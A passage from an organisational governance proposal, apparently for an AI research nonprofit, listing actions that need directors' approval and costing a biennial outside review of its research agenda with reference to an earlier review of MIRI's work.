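- use a false identity or hide who is paying for a campaign;
- spend more than a quarter of its reserves on an emergency.

The directors' consent wouldn't make an illegal act acceptable, and they should refuse to discuss one. For everything else, they should promise an answer within 48 hours so that the organisation can still act in a real emergency. The list applies however many lives someone thinks are at stake, because people who are about to break an ordinary rule for the mission can nearly always claim that the number is large. Staff should write the list when nothing urgent is happening.

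#### What it would cost

The estimate assumes that reviewers charge $1,200 a day. A day of staff or directors' time costs $1,000, at the usual $125 an hour.

| Item, every two years | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors set questions and choose reviewers | 2 | $2,000 |
| Staff prepare papers and write predictions | 4 | $4,000 |
| Three reviewers, five days each | 15 | $18,000 |
| One reviewer writes the joint report | 2 | $2,400 |
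| Staff time for 12 interviews, 2 hours each | 3 | $3,000 |
| Board's reply and six-month follow-up | 5 | $5,000 |
| Total | 31 | $34,400 |

That is $17,200 a year, or 0.7% of the budget. The reviewers' time is the least certain item. Dewey spent 100 hours, more than 12 working days, on MIRI's agenda, so five days per reviewer may be too few for abstract research. Doubling the days would raise the total to $52,400, or about 1% of the budget a year. Written replies from staff who know the work could save reviewers some time, and reviewers should tell the board if they didn't understand something well enough to judge it.

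The organisation should pay for the review itself and send its grantmaker the summary when everyone else gets it. MIRI's reviewers were advising a possible funder, which made their opinions matter more but also gave MIRI a good reason to make its work look as strong as possible. Staff will probably admit more doubts to reviewers who report to the board.

AI changes quickly, so a plan reviewed every two years can go out of date well before the next review. If something happens that staff said would change their minds, the board should bring the review forward.
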